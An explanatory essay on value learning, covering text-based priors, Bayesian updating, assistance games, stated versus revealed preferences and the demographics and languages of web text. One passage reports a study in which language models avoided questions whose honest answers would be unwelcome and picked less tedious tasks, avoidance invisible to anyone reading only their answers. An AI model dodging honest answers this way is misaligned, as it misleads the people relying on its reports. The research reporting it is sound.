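# Biases in web text and the values a machine learns from it

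## Text as a starting point for learning human values

Value learning is an approach to building artificial agents in which the agent starts without a fixed goal, infers what people want, and acts on its best estimate so far. Such an agent, called a value learner, can learn from people's choices, answers to questions, corrections, or writing. One proposal is to have it read text before it does anything else, so that it already has an estimate of human values when it first interacts with the people it will serve. But writing misrepresents what people want, often in the same direction, so a learner that starts from text may begin with high confidence in a wrong estimate.

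Value learning grew out of the difficulty of writing goals by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), programmers who try to list everything a robotic car should take into account always leave something out. One researcher described getting stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled for something like a plastic bag in the wind, because its programmers had told it to avoid contact with moving objects. In 2011 Daniel Dewey suggested giving an agent many candidate goals instead of one. According to LessWrong's entry on value learning, the agent assigns a probability to each of a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how much someone wants them), revises the probabilities as it interacts with the world, and picks the action with the best average score across the pool. In *Artificial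 Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell put a similar idea into three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Writing is a form of human behaviour and the largest record of people's concerns. A machine that knew nothing of those concerns would have to learn them by watching, asking or trying things, and trying things can do damage. A household robot that doesn't know people prize old letters may throw them out with the newspapers, and learn of its mistake from the owner's distress only after the letters are gone. Russell made the case for reading first in an essay for Edge. Books and films hold plenty of data about what people do and also, "crucially, about our attitudes to those actions", which bare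 observation often lacks. A newspaper report of a theft, for example, shows that people condemned it, whereas footage may show only the theft. He would have the machine start with very broad assumptions about human values, avoid risks, and explore literature and history at length, in conversation with people, before taking any serious action. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he added that novels let machines build "a general prior about human preferences", which they then refine for each individual. The tension in this plan is that reading narrows the machine's broad assumptions before it acts, and whether it narrows them towards the truth depends on how the machine interprets what it reads.

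The practical half of the argument has some experimental support. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) how a person would trade one thing against another, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. They turned the answers into a starting estimate of each person's preferences and tested it on seven sets of choices by real people. With no data on a person's earlier choices, this estimate predicted choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed one. On trips around London, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 61.9%. The head start was useful but small. By a measure that penalises misplaced confidence, it was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. The choices concerned trains, cars, beer and credit cards, and people have less reason to misdescribe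 themselves on these subjects than on moral questions.

### An invented household

As an example of the harder kind of question, suppose a family puts a household assistant in charge of its accounts. The assistant started from web text and has only just met the family. Some money is left at the end of the month, and the assistant must decide whether to give part of the family's income to charity. If web text contains a lot of praise for giving and few defences of keeping the money, the assistant infers that the family would approve. But this family would not, because it puts what it can spare towards a grandmother's care, which nobody has ever had a reason to write down.

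θ (theta) is the value of the gift to the family. It is positive if they would be glad of the gift and negative if they would regret it. The true θ is negative, but the assistant estimates that it is positive. The example simplifies by treating the family as one person with one set of preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied machines that serve several people who want different things, and pointed out that those people may have reason to mislead the machine about their preferences, a problem this example leaves out.

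### Priors and observation models

The standard account of how a learner should change its mind is Bayesian updating, which fits on one line:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ)

Here D is the evidence. The prior, P(θ), is the probability the learner assigns to each possible θ before seeing D. The likelihood, P(D | θ), is the probability of seeing D if that θ is true. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the learner's belief after seeing D. A value prior is what a value learner believes about human preferences before it interacts with the people it serves.

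The likelihood comes from an observation model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences produce the text or behaviour that the learner sees. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% confident that the family would approve of the gift, which is odds of nine to one. It then reads a message in which a parent complains that money is tight. If it assumes that disapproving families write such things three times as often as approving ones, the odds fall to nine to three and its confidence to 75%. If it assumes that both kinds of family complain about money equally often, its confidence stays at 90%.

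Researchers have tried several observation models. The simplest assumes that the person is an expert who always chooses the best action for their goals. A looser version assumes a noisy expert, who is more likely to choose an action the more it is worth to them. For language, *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) assumes that speakers choose words that both get the right action done and describe what they want. When booking a flight, for example, a user's wording can show that the airline matters to them while leaving open whether they like expensive flights in general. The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treat language only as a description of actions. Words also carry information beyond their literal meaning. Rohin Shah, summarising Russell's book *Human Compatible*, notes that a person who asks for a cup of coffee probably believes that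 there is reasonably priced coffee nearby. If there is none, the machine should ask what to do rather than travel hundreds of miles to get it.

A learner that builds its prior from text uses an observation model, even if its designers never wrote one down. For example, if it counts a thousand posts praising charity as a thousand people who would welcome having their own money taken for charity, it assumes that what people write matches what they want. A model or prior is misspecified if a false assumption behind it makes it leave out the truth or give it far too little weight.

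Enough observation of the family would often make the prior irrelevant, but behaviour cannot settle everything. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the same observed behaviour may be the best possible under infinitely many reward functions (rules that score outcomes). A family that never gives to charity might dislike charity, be short of money, or give in some way that the accounts do not show. When the evidence cannot separate such explanations, the machine's choice between them depends on the prior.

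### The assistance game

The assistance game is a formal model of what a learner should do, whereas Bayes' rule describes what it should believe. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game for one person and one machine. It starts with a situation and a value of θ drawn at random from a probability distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. On each turn both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The machine therefore scores well only by serving preferences that it has to work out, which gives it a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach. It also gives the machine a reason for deference, which means letting the person decide or accepting a correction instead of acting on its own estimate. The off-switch game, a smaller model of the same kind,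 shows that this reason holds only under certain conditions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the current situation and the machine's belief about θ. Before any evidence arrives, that belief is the prior, and one of their examples shows how much the prior can matter. A robot makes office supplies for a person who values paperclips at θ and staples at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. It can make 50 of each, or 90 of one kind. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is. A robot whose belief averages 0.5 will choose this, because 90 of either kind has an expected worth of only 45. If its belief averages 0.6 instead, 90 paperclips have an expected worth of 54, so it makes paperclips. But if the person's true θ is 0.2, those paperclips are worth only 18, far less than the 50 it would have produced by hedging with 50 of each. A prior drawn from text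 is valuable because it lets a machine stop hedging, but this can do harm when the prior is wrong.

Within the game, this cannot happen systematically, because chance draws θ from P₀, so the prior is correct by definition. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* keeps the same assumption in its 2026 version of the game, where both players know the starting distribution. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) also rely on it in *AssistanceZero*, where they trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player had in mind. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of the house, and the player needed 158 building actions instead of the 200 needed alone. When a person broke one block of a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the rest of the extra row. But the test houses came from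 the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant had learned from the right distribution. An assistant that learns its prior from web text has no such guarantee, because the real families it helps are not drawn from that distribution.

### Two forms of text-based prior

Text can give a learner a prior in two different ways. One is an explicit probability distribution over reward functions. Arcanjo and colleagues used a language model's answers to set the centre of a bell curve for each preference, chose the width themselves, and used Bayes' rule to update the curves as choices came in. Anyone can check which reward functions such a prior makes likely and calculate how much evidence it would take to change it.

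The other form of prior is the weights of a language model, the numbers that training has adjusted. Developers commonly take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further on people's judgements. Reward models, for example, are trained on human comparisons to score answers. The weights still contain what the model learned from text when this further training begins, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models inherit differences in values from the language models they start from. Calling the weights a prior is partly a metaphor, because they contain no list of possible reward functions with probabilities, and further training adjusts them step by step to fit the comparisons without explicitly using Bayes' rule. One has to train the model and observe what changes to learn how strongly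 such a prior resists the new data.

(Some designs sit between the two. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) and *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) use text to teach a model which conduct a society regards as normal, and then use that model to steer an agent's actions.)

### Noise and bias

Any body of text contains errors about what people want, and most of them may be harmless. Some writers exaggerate their generosity and others play it down; some are joking, or in a bad mood. Errors that fall at random in either direction are noise, and they cancel as the evidence grows. Bias is error that leans the same way each time. If a learner averages n independent statements, each with the same lean b and a random scatter of standard deviation σ, its expected squared error is

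b² + σ²/n

More text reduces the random error but not the bias. Suppose that people who write about charity overstate what they would like to give by an average of 4% of income, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An estimate that averages a hundred of their statements would typically be off by about 4.1 points. Averaging a million would reduce the error to about 4.0 points, and more text would not bring it below that.

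The same thing can happen when a designer questions a language model repeatedly. Arcanjo and colleagues tried averaging eight answers for each Swiss traveller instead of using one, and the predictions got slightly worse. They also tried using the spread of the eight answers as a measure of the model's uncertainty, which made the prior so narrow that the system could hardly learn from the traveller's own choices. The answers varied because a language model picks its words with some randomness, and this variation didn't indicate how far their average was from the traveller's actual preferences.

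### Three ways for a value prior to be wrong

A prior can be centred on the wrong value. The household assistant's best guess about the gift, for example, is above zero when the true value is below. If the prior is wide, the error does some harm at first but then shrinks, because each sign of what the family really wants moves the estimate closer to the truth.

A prior can also be too narrow, giving too little probability to values far from its centre. This does little damage if the centre is right, but if it is wrong, the family may complain for months before the estimate crosses zero. Language models seem prone to this error when they state their own uncertainty. Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range around each answer and had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned as fast as it did with a width they had set themselves. To separate errors of centre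 from errors of spread, they gave their prior the widths and correlations of one fitted to real survey data. Its accuracy before the first choice changed by at most two points, so the gap that remained at that stage came from the centre. Once choices started to arrive, the same substitution made the system learn faster on six of the seven datasets, so an error of spread mostly affects how long the system takes to correct a wrong centre.

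Worse, a prior can lack a dimension that people care about. Suppose the assistant describes every family by a single number, running from selfish to generous. That number cannot represent a duty to a particular grandmother. When the family objects to the gift, the assistant can only conclude that the family is less generous than it thought, and next month it may cut the payments for her care as well. More evidence does not help, because Bayes' rule only adjusts the probabilities of possibilities already in the prior. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier assistance games for drawing preferences from a set fixed in advance. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may add later that the cake is for twelve people and must contain no dairy. The paper's system keeps its list of goals in plain language and can add to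 it during the conversation, so it would be able to include the duty to the grandmother as soon as somebody mentioned her. Until then, the new candidates come from a language model, which could be slow to suggest a concern that people seldom write about.

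## What people say they want and what they choose

The values a machine can learn from text are mostly the ones people state. Since the early 1970s, economists have compared what people say they want with what they do when the choice is real, and the two often differ. Choices can also mislead, though for different reasons, so a designer can't simply rely on them instead.

### Statements and choices

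A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose. A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices suggest they want. The second idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to describe consumers by what they buy, without assuming anything about what goes on in their heads. Suppose that someone buys a basket of goods x at prices p, and that another basket y would have cost no more:

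p · x ≥ p · y

Here p · x is the cost of basket x at those prices. The buyer could have bought y but chose x, so the purchase reveals a preference for x over y. A buyer passes Samuelson's consistency test if they never buy y on another day when they can afford x. If someone's purchases are consistent enough, an economist can construct a utility function that fits them all.

Economists usually also treat the fitted function as a description of the person's true interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the two in *How are Preferences Revealed?* and call the true interests normative preferences. θ in the household example counts as a normative preference because it doesn't depend on what the family has said about charity or done before.

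Text holds mostly stated preferences because choosing and writing are separate acts. A family's payment for a grandmother's care is recorded at a bank, while a stranger can write on the web that everybody should give away a tenth of their income without giving any money. Some text does record choices, such as court judgments, sales figures and diaries (though a diarist decides which of the day's choices to write down). Some websites also store choices alongside text, such as votes for a joke. But a model trained only on the sentences gets much more information about what people think they would or should do than about what they choose.

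### How far people overstate what they would pay

Researchers usually measure the gap by asking people what they would pay for something, then finding out what they or similar people pay when the money is real. The amount by which the first figure exceeds the second is called hypothetical bias. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, people consistently said they would pay more for hunting permits than they did pay, while stated and actual payments for pints of strawberries matched.

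Measuring the most a person would pay takes some care, because a buyer who expects to haggle has a reason to start low. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a lottery that addresses this problem. The participant names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below her figure, she must buy at the drawn price, and otherwise she can't buy at all. She does best by naming her true figure. If a mug is worth $8 to her and she says $12, she may have to pay $10 for it. If she says $5, she may miss the chance to buy it for $6.

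List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pointed out that some of those studies had used one method to get the hypothetical answer and another to get the real payment, so the change of method could have caused some of the gap. They kept only studies that used the same method for both, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The average ratio of hypothetical to real payment was still 2.60, but a few very large ratios, one of them above 25, had pulled it up. The median was 1.35, which means that in a typical comparison people overstated what they would pay by about a third.

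The ratio of what people said they would pay to what they paid also grew with the stated sum. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, people who said they would pay $10 paid about $10, those who said $21.50 paid about two thirds of that, and those who said $32.50 paid half.

Later reviews disagree on the size of the overstatement. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, puts it at a factor of two. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found 21% across 77 studies, with a larger gap for specialty goods and expensive products. They explain the effect of price by noting that people's budgets don't limit imaginary purchases. A designer who halved every stated sum would therefore overcorrect for groceries and probably undercorrect for large gifts.

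For the household assistant, even a moderate overstatement can reverse the sign of θ. Suppose the family says it would happily give $32.50 to a local hospice but, like the typical person in Murphy and colleagues' model, actually values the gift at about $16. If the assistant sends the hospice $25, it calculates that the family is $7.50 better off, when the family is nearly $9 worse off. The family does like the hospice, but it exaggerated how much, and $25 falls between the stated value and the actual one.

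*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed 131 studies and found that researchers can reduce the bias by warning people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate, persuading them that their answers will have consequences, or asking them afterwards how certain they are. People who write on the web get none of these prompts, which is a reason to suspect that they exaggerate more in their posts than respondents do in surveys. The experiments did not test this, because they measured only answers to researchers' questions.

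### Why answers and actions differ

Murphy and colleagues found no agreement on what causes hypothetical bias. The cause matters to a learner because it determines whether, and in which direction, people's answers are skewed. If people find it hard to put a price on things, their errors are mostly noise. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is a bias because it pushes everybody's answers in the same direction.

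The direction of the bias would depend on the subject. People gain more esteem by claiming to care about a charity or a wetland than by claiming to like an expensive beer. In List and Gallet's data, the overstatement was smaller for private goods than for public ones such as environmental protection. This was one of the results that held up when Murphy and colleagues rechecked them, though the evidence for it was weaker in their own data. Social desirability would explain the pattern, but so would inexperience, since people are used to buying beer but not wetlands. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that people may answer strategically if they suspect that their answers will influence future prices, which could even give shoppers a motive to understate what they would pay.

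An answer can also be sincere and still be a poor guide to action, because people want different things at different times. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with an investment that costs 4 units of well-being and brings 6 units one period later. The person making it counts anything that happens now in full and anything that happens later at half its value. When she considers the investment in advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so she values it at

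−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

and she plans to go ahead. When the day comes, the cost is immediate and only the benefit is halved:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

Some people plan to save but back out every time unless something commits them beforehand. When such a person writes on Sunday that she will start saving on Monday, she accurately describes how saving looks to her on Sunday. A model trained on a million such posts will predict far more saving than takes place.

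But the example doesn't show which of the two valuations the learner should serve. Her behaviour on Monday counts against the plan, but most people would hesitate to say that it reflects what she wants better than the plan does.

### When choices mislead

Murphy and colleagues, like most researchers in their field, assume that what a buyer actually pays for something shows what it is worth to them. This assumption is reasonable for a small purchase, such as a pint of strawberries. Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which it often fails for larger decisions. Their evidence comes mostly from pensions, where the stakes are high and the records are good.

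What people choose can depend on the default. Four American companies changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. Once the companies enrolled everybody automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in it. The employees had the same options under both rules. A learner that treated enrolment as a revealed preference would infer from the first group that most workers don't want the plan and from the second that nearly all of them do. Some employees who accepted the default may have procrastinated, and others may have taken it as advice.

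Complexity has a similar effect. In one set of savings plans, every ten additional investment funds offered were associated with a fall in participation of 1.5 to 2 percentage points, though a longer menu is unlikely to have made people want a pension less. Marketing can also lead people to choose against their interests. Some funds charge ten times as much as others that track the same American share index, and differences in service don't explain why some customers pay the higher fees.

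People also have little chance to learn from a decision they make only once. Workers tend to believe that shares in their own employer are less risky than a fund spread over many companies. After Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing collapsed and their employees lost their savings, workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers. An observer who assumed that these workers understood the risks would infer that they enjoy taking them.

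The last case is choice over time, as in the investment example. In each case, an observer sees only the behaviour that a preference and a mistake produce together.

### Engagement and stated wishes on Twitter

Social media ranking systems rely on revealed preference. They predict what a user will reply to, share or linger over, and show more of it, on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

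In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They also judged how angry each tweet's author was and whether the tweet expressed hostility to a political group.

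Users rated the system's selection slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. Those it picked were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier, and users felt worse about the other political side after reading the system's selection. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than when tweets appear in chronological order.

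Users' stated preferences can be biased too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The pool held only about twenty tweets per person, and the ranking system had chosen half of them, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of the problem. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Even so, it is hard to treat either the clicks or the ratings as an accurate record of what these people want.

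A longer experiment suggests that some engagement is weak evidence of what users value. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month trial that compared three feeds: one based on engagement, one in chronological order, and one that reduced the reach of extreme users and made toxic posts less likely to appear. With the third feed, people saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. If they had wanted the toxic posts they used to engage with, they would probably have missed them. However, participants reported their own enjoyment, so this is another case of judging people's choices by their statements.

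### Learning from two biased sources

If neither source is the standard, a learner has to treat both as evidence about something that it can't observe directly. Let v be the monthly sum that the family would, on reflection, be glad to give. What they say, s, and what they do, c, each depart from it by some bias:

s = v + b_s  and  c = v + b_c

(The equations leave out random errors.) Suppose the family says it would like to give $50 a month but gives $10. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that b_s − b_c = $40, and the two sources can't establish anything more. Perhaps v is $50 and the family keeps forgetting to arrange the payment. Perhaps v is $10 and the family overstates what it wants to give. It could also be $30, with some of each. Another year of similar conversations and bank statements wouldn't rule out any of these possibilities.

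Agreement between the sources doesn't prove that they're accurate either. If a family both praises and practises the kind of giving its neighbours expect, s and c will match, but both could be well above v.

To get further, the learner needs an assumption or a different kind of evidence. Beshears and colleagues discuss six approaches, which they consider complementary but not ideal. One is to build a full model of behaviour, including the mistakes, and then add explicit principles for deciding which parts of the behaviour to respect. For example, an economist might respect people's attitudes to risk but not their impatience. In value learning terms, this combines an observation model with a moral judgement that can't be learned from the data. The approach also works poorly if the model of behaviour is wrong.

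Another approach is to have people make an active decision instead of relying on a default. The household assistant could easily ask the family whether to send $25 to the hospice this month, and mention that the money would otherwise go towards the grandmother's care. The answer would still be a statement, but it would concern a real payment with the alternative in view, and the experiments on hypothetical bias suggest that such answers are more reliable. Beshears and colleagues also include people's own reports among their six approaches, so they don't treat stated preferences as worthless. A learner trained only on text is in a worse position than the one in the equations, because it has many examples of s and few of c, and may not detect the gap between them.

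People also have preferences that they can't fully state even when they try. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgements that people made during real activities, such as upvoting a story, accepting a paper or merging a programmer's code. They tried to predict these judgements both with the best criteria that could be put into words or a computer program and with a language model trained directly on the texts and judgements. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the trained model could predict, compared with between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

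The remainder may not all be tacit knowledge, since Spangher and colleagues say they ruled out only the other explanations they could test. But they found that the more a model relied on criteria put into words, the more of the unstated part it lost. A value learner that relies on people's descriptions of what they like could lose it in the same way, even if every description were honest.

### Gaps between what language models say and choose

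Language models learn from text in which people's principles and people's conduct often disagree, so one might expect the models to show the same disagreement. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for it with 23 general questions, each paired with several specific situations. A model might first answer whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decide whether a car should swerve into one pedestrian, or two, to spare five others. Gu and colleagues took the answer to the general question as the stated preference and the decision in the situation as the revealed one. They asked each general question in ten different wordings to estimate how often the model endorsed a principle, and then measured how far that frequency moved once there was a context:

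D = | P(principle given the context) − P(principle) |

D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a typical situation moved the probability of following a principle by more than a third of the full scale.

Some of that movement may come from the questions. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching situation, the model plays Peter and picks between a richer woman and a more attractive one. A model could hold one view about people in general and make the other choice as Peter without contradicting itself. In another pair, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes. The model must then fill in "she" or "he" for a nurse, even if it has no view about the nurse's gender.

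Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much difference it makes to force models to choose. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them two at a time. They obtained a second ranking from the models' decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When the models had to choose every time, agreement varied widely. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, agreement rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. When they could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models, because they gave so many neutral answers that little remained to rank.

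The same models therefore look fairly consistent or wholly inconsistent depending on which answers the researcher allows. The gap may still be real, but any single number for it, like Gu and colleagues' 0.37, depends on the questionnaire as well as the model. Mahajan and colleagues also told each model its own stated ranking before giving it the dilemmas. This seldom brought the model's decisions into line with the ranking, and the Claude models became less consistent.

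All of these decisions were hypothetical, including the ones that counted as revealed. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Gu and colleagues' experiment in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and in their own experiment the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They gave 20 models from ten providers choices such as whether to convert a shorter or a longer list of temperatures, or which of two questions to answer. The models picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. That effect is large enough that, with other features held constant, a model would choose the comparison question over one of these about six times in seven.

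This last result bears on social desirability. Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Salecha and others which found that language models, like people, skew their survey answers towards what is socially approved. A model that avoids unwelcome questions doesn't have to skew its answers, and someone who read only the answers it gave wouldn't notice the avoidance. Wang and colleagues detected it because they recorded which question the model left.

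### Whether models predict talk or conduct

Gu and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues compared a model's statements with its own choices, and Wang and colleagues studied only the choices. None of them measured whether a model has learned what people say instead of what they do, which is a separate matter from whether the model is consistent. A model could say it would give $50 to a hospice, and do so whenever an experiment let it, yet wrongly predict that families who give $10 will also give $50. Another model could contradict itself from one prompt to the next but still accurately predict both what a family will say and what it will pay, which would make it far more useful to a value learner.

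The language model that Arcanjo and colleagues tested helped to predict real choices of trains and credit cards, so it had learned something about behaviour from text. But the researchers did not check whether its errors tended towards the respectable answer, and there may be no respectable answer on such subjects. Spangher and colleagues showed that a model can learn behaviour that people fail to put into words if it trains on records of that behaviour. Their result does not show how much a model learns from sentences alone.

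The experiments on hypothetical bias provide most of what a direct test would need, because they record both what people said they would pay and what they or similar people paid. A researcher could describe the setting to a model and ask it to predict the real payment. Where people said $32.50 and paid $16, a prediction near $30 would mean that the model had learned what people say, while one near $16 would mean that it had allowed for the gap. Errors scattered evenly around $16 would be noise. Unpublished results would be best, because the published ones are probably in the training data and the model might have memorized them. The items would have to range from strawberries to charitable donations, to show whether the errors grow as social approval becomes a factor. Experiments on models' own preferences cannot replace this test, because they don't record what any person did.

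## Who writes the text, and in which languages

Even a model that corrected for every exaggeration in what people write would learn only about the people who write. For someone's writing to reach a training set, they have to be online, they have to post something, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds) has to be able to reach it, and a quality filter has to keep the page. Because the losses multiply, a group whose members are half as likely as other people to get through each of these four steps ends up with a sixteenth as much text per head.

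### Who is online and who posts

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the Internet in 2026. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports this estimate from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology. The widest gap is between high-income countries, where 93% of people are online, and low-income countries, where 32% are. The share is 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas, and it is 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among everyone else. The figures for men and women are closer, at 79% and 74%, which would make women about 48% of Internet users if there were equal numbers of men and women. Lack of a connection therefore prevents most people in low-income countries from contributing to web text, but relatively few women.

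Many Internet users only read, watch or send private messages, which adds nothing to the public web. According to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), most users have basic skills, but more advanced skills, such as creating content, are developing more slowly. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) uses Internet traffic as a rough indication of whose activity ends up in large datasets, though it notes that traffic doesn't measure this directly. A mobile subscription in a high-income country carries about six times as much data as one in a low-income country. But a single film can use more data than years of posting, so this ratio is weak evidence of who writes.

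### When a few people write most of the words

On many forums, a few regulars write most of the posts. Suppose that 10 of a forum's 100 members write 80% of its text. Eight of these ten are in favour of giving part of one's income to charity, but only 36 of the 90 quieter members are. A learner that weighs opinions by the amount of text behind them will calculate

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

and conclude that 72% of the members favour giving. The true figure is 44%. Every member may have given an honest opinion, and the learner still gets the majority wrong.

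Concentration matters even if the regulars and the quieter members agree on average, because it leaves the learner with less evidence than the amount of text suggests. Let wᵢ be member i's share of the text. If the members form their opinions independently, the average opinion in the text is about as noisy as the average of

1 / Σ wᵢ²

people who all write the same amount. For this forum that comes to about 16 people, although 100 wrote something. A learner that treated each post as a new person might think it had heard from thousands.

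Organisations can supply a large share of the text in the same way. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted state media pages in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English. State media supplied 5.3% of the Arabic pages and 3.4% of the Turkish ones, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese, because those two languages have so much other web content. In several languages with little text online, the outlets of one or a few states supplied between 5% and 18%. A model that learns such a language from the web may be trained on thousands of repetitions of a government's account of what citizens want, and on little text from the citizens themselves.

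### What the crawler collects

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit of the same name. Its June 2026 crawl contains 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains (Common Crawl, 2026). That is roughly one domain for every 190 Internet users, though a forum or blogging platform counts as one domain however many people write on it.

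The crawler can't read private messages or pages behind a password. It obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what a site's owner wants crawlers to skip, and it tries not to overload servers. As a result, highly ranked domains tend to have too few pages in the archive for their importance, according to the notes to the crawl's statistics on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. This could tilt the views in the archive in either direction, depending on which popular sites block the crawler.

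Some of the pages have no human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled an average of 72,000 pages from each of 71 editions of the crawl and ran them through detectors for machine-generated text. Machine-generated pages increase the amount of text but not the number of people writing it, and they can repeat biases that the model learned from earlier text.

### Languages in the crawl

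Language is the easiest part of this to measure. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list 30 languages with each one's share of pages in the March 2026 crawl and its number of speakers. The table below shows ten of them. The last column is each language's share of pages divided by its speakers' share of the world's population (about 8.3 billion), so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

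| Language | Share of pages | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 1,500 | 18% | 2.3 |
| German | 5.98% | 135 | 1.6% | 3.7 |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 125 | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 1,100 | 13% | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 560 | 6.7% | 0.69 |
| Czech | 1.15% | 10 | 0.12% | 9.5 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 200 | 2.4% | 0.46 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 | 4.5% | 0.15 |
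| Tamil | 0.049% | 85 | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 80 | 1.0% | 0.01 |

English has by far the most pages, but Czech, German and Japanese have more pages per speaker. There are more pages in Czech than in Arabic, which has 37 times as many speakers. The table includes second-language speakers, so one person can be counted in several rows. The page shares are approximate because software identified each page's language, and Burkert and colleagues think it probably missed some pages in non-Latin scripts.

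A language's share of pages is only a rough guide to how much its speakers write, because they often write in another language. Only about a quarter of English speakers learned it as their first language. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine web is largely in English, so the crawl contains far more writing by Filipinos than the tiny share for Tagalog suggests. It contains much less from Filipinos who don't write in English, who may differ from the others in schooling, income and where they live.

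Other estimates of English's share of the web vary widely. W3Techs (2026) counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.7%. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts it at only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI, a project that studies languages on the Internet, argues that earlier methods exaggerated the share of English because they did not account for how many sites come in several languages. It estimates that English makes up between 20% and 27% of the whole web. OBDILCI has yet to publish its method in full, and the results confirm its own predictions, so others need to check them. If they are right, the share of English in the crawl is one and a half to two times its share of the web. A model trains on the crawl, though, so the 41% is the better guide to its training text.

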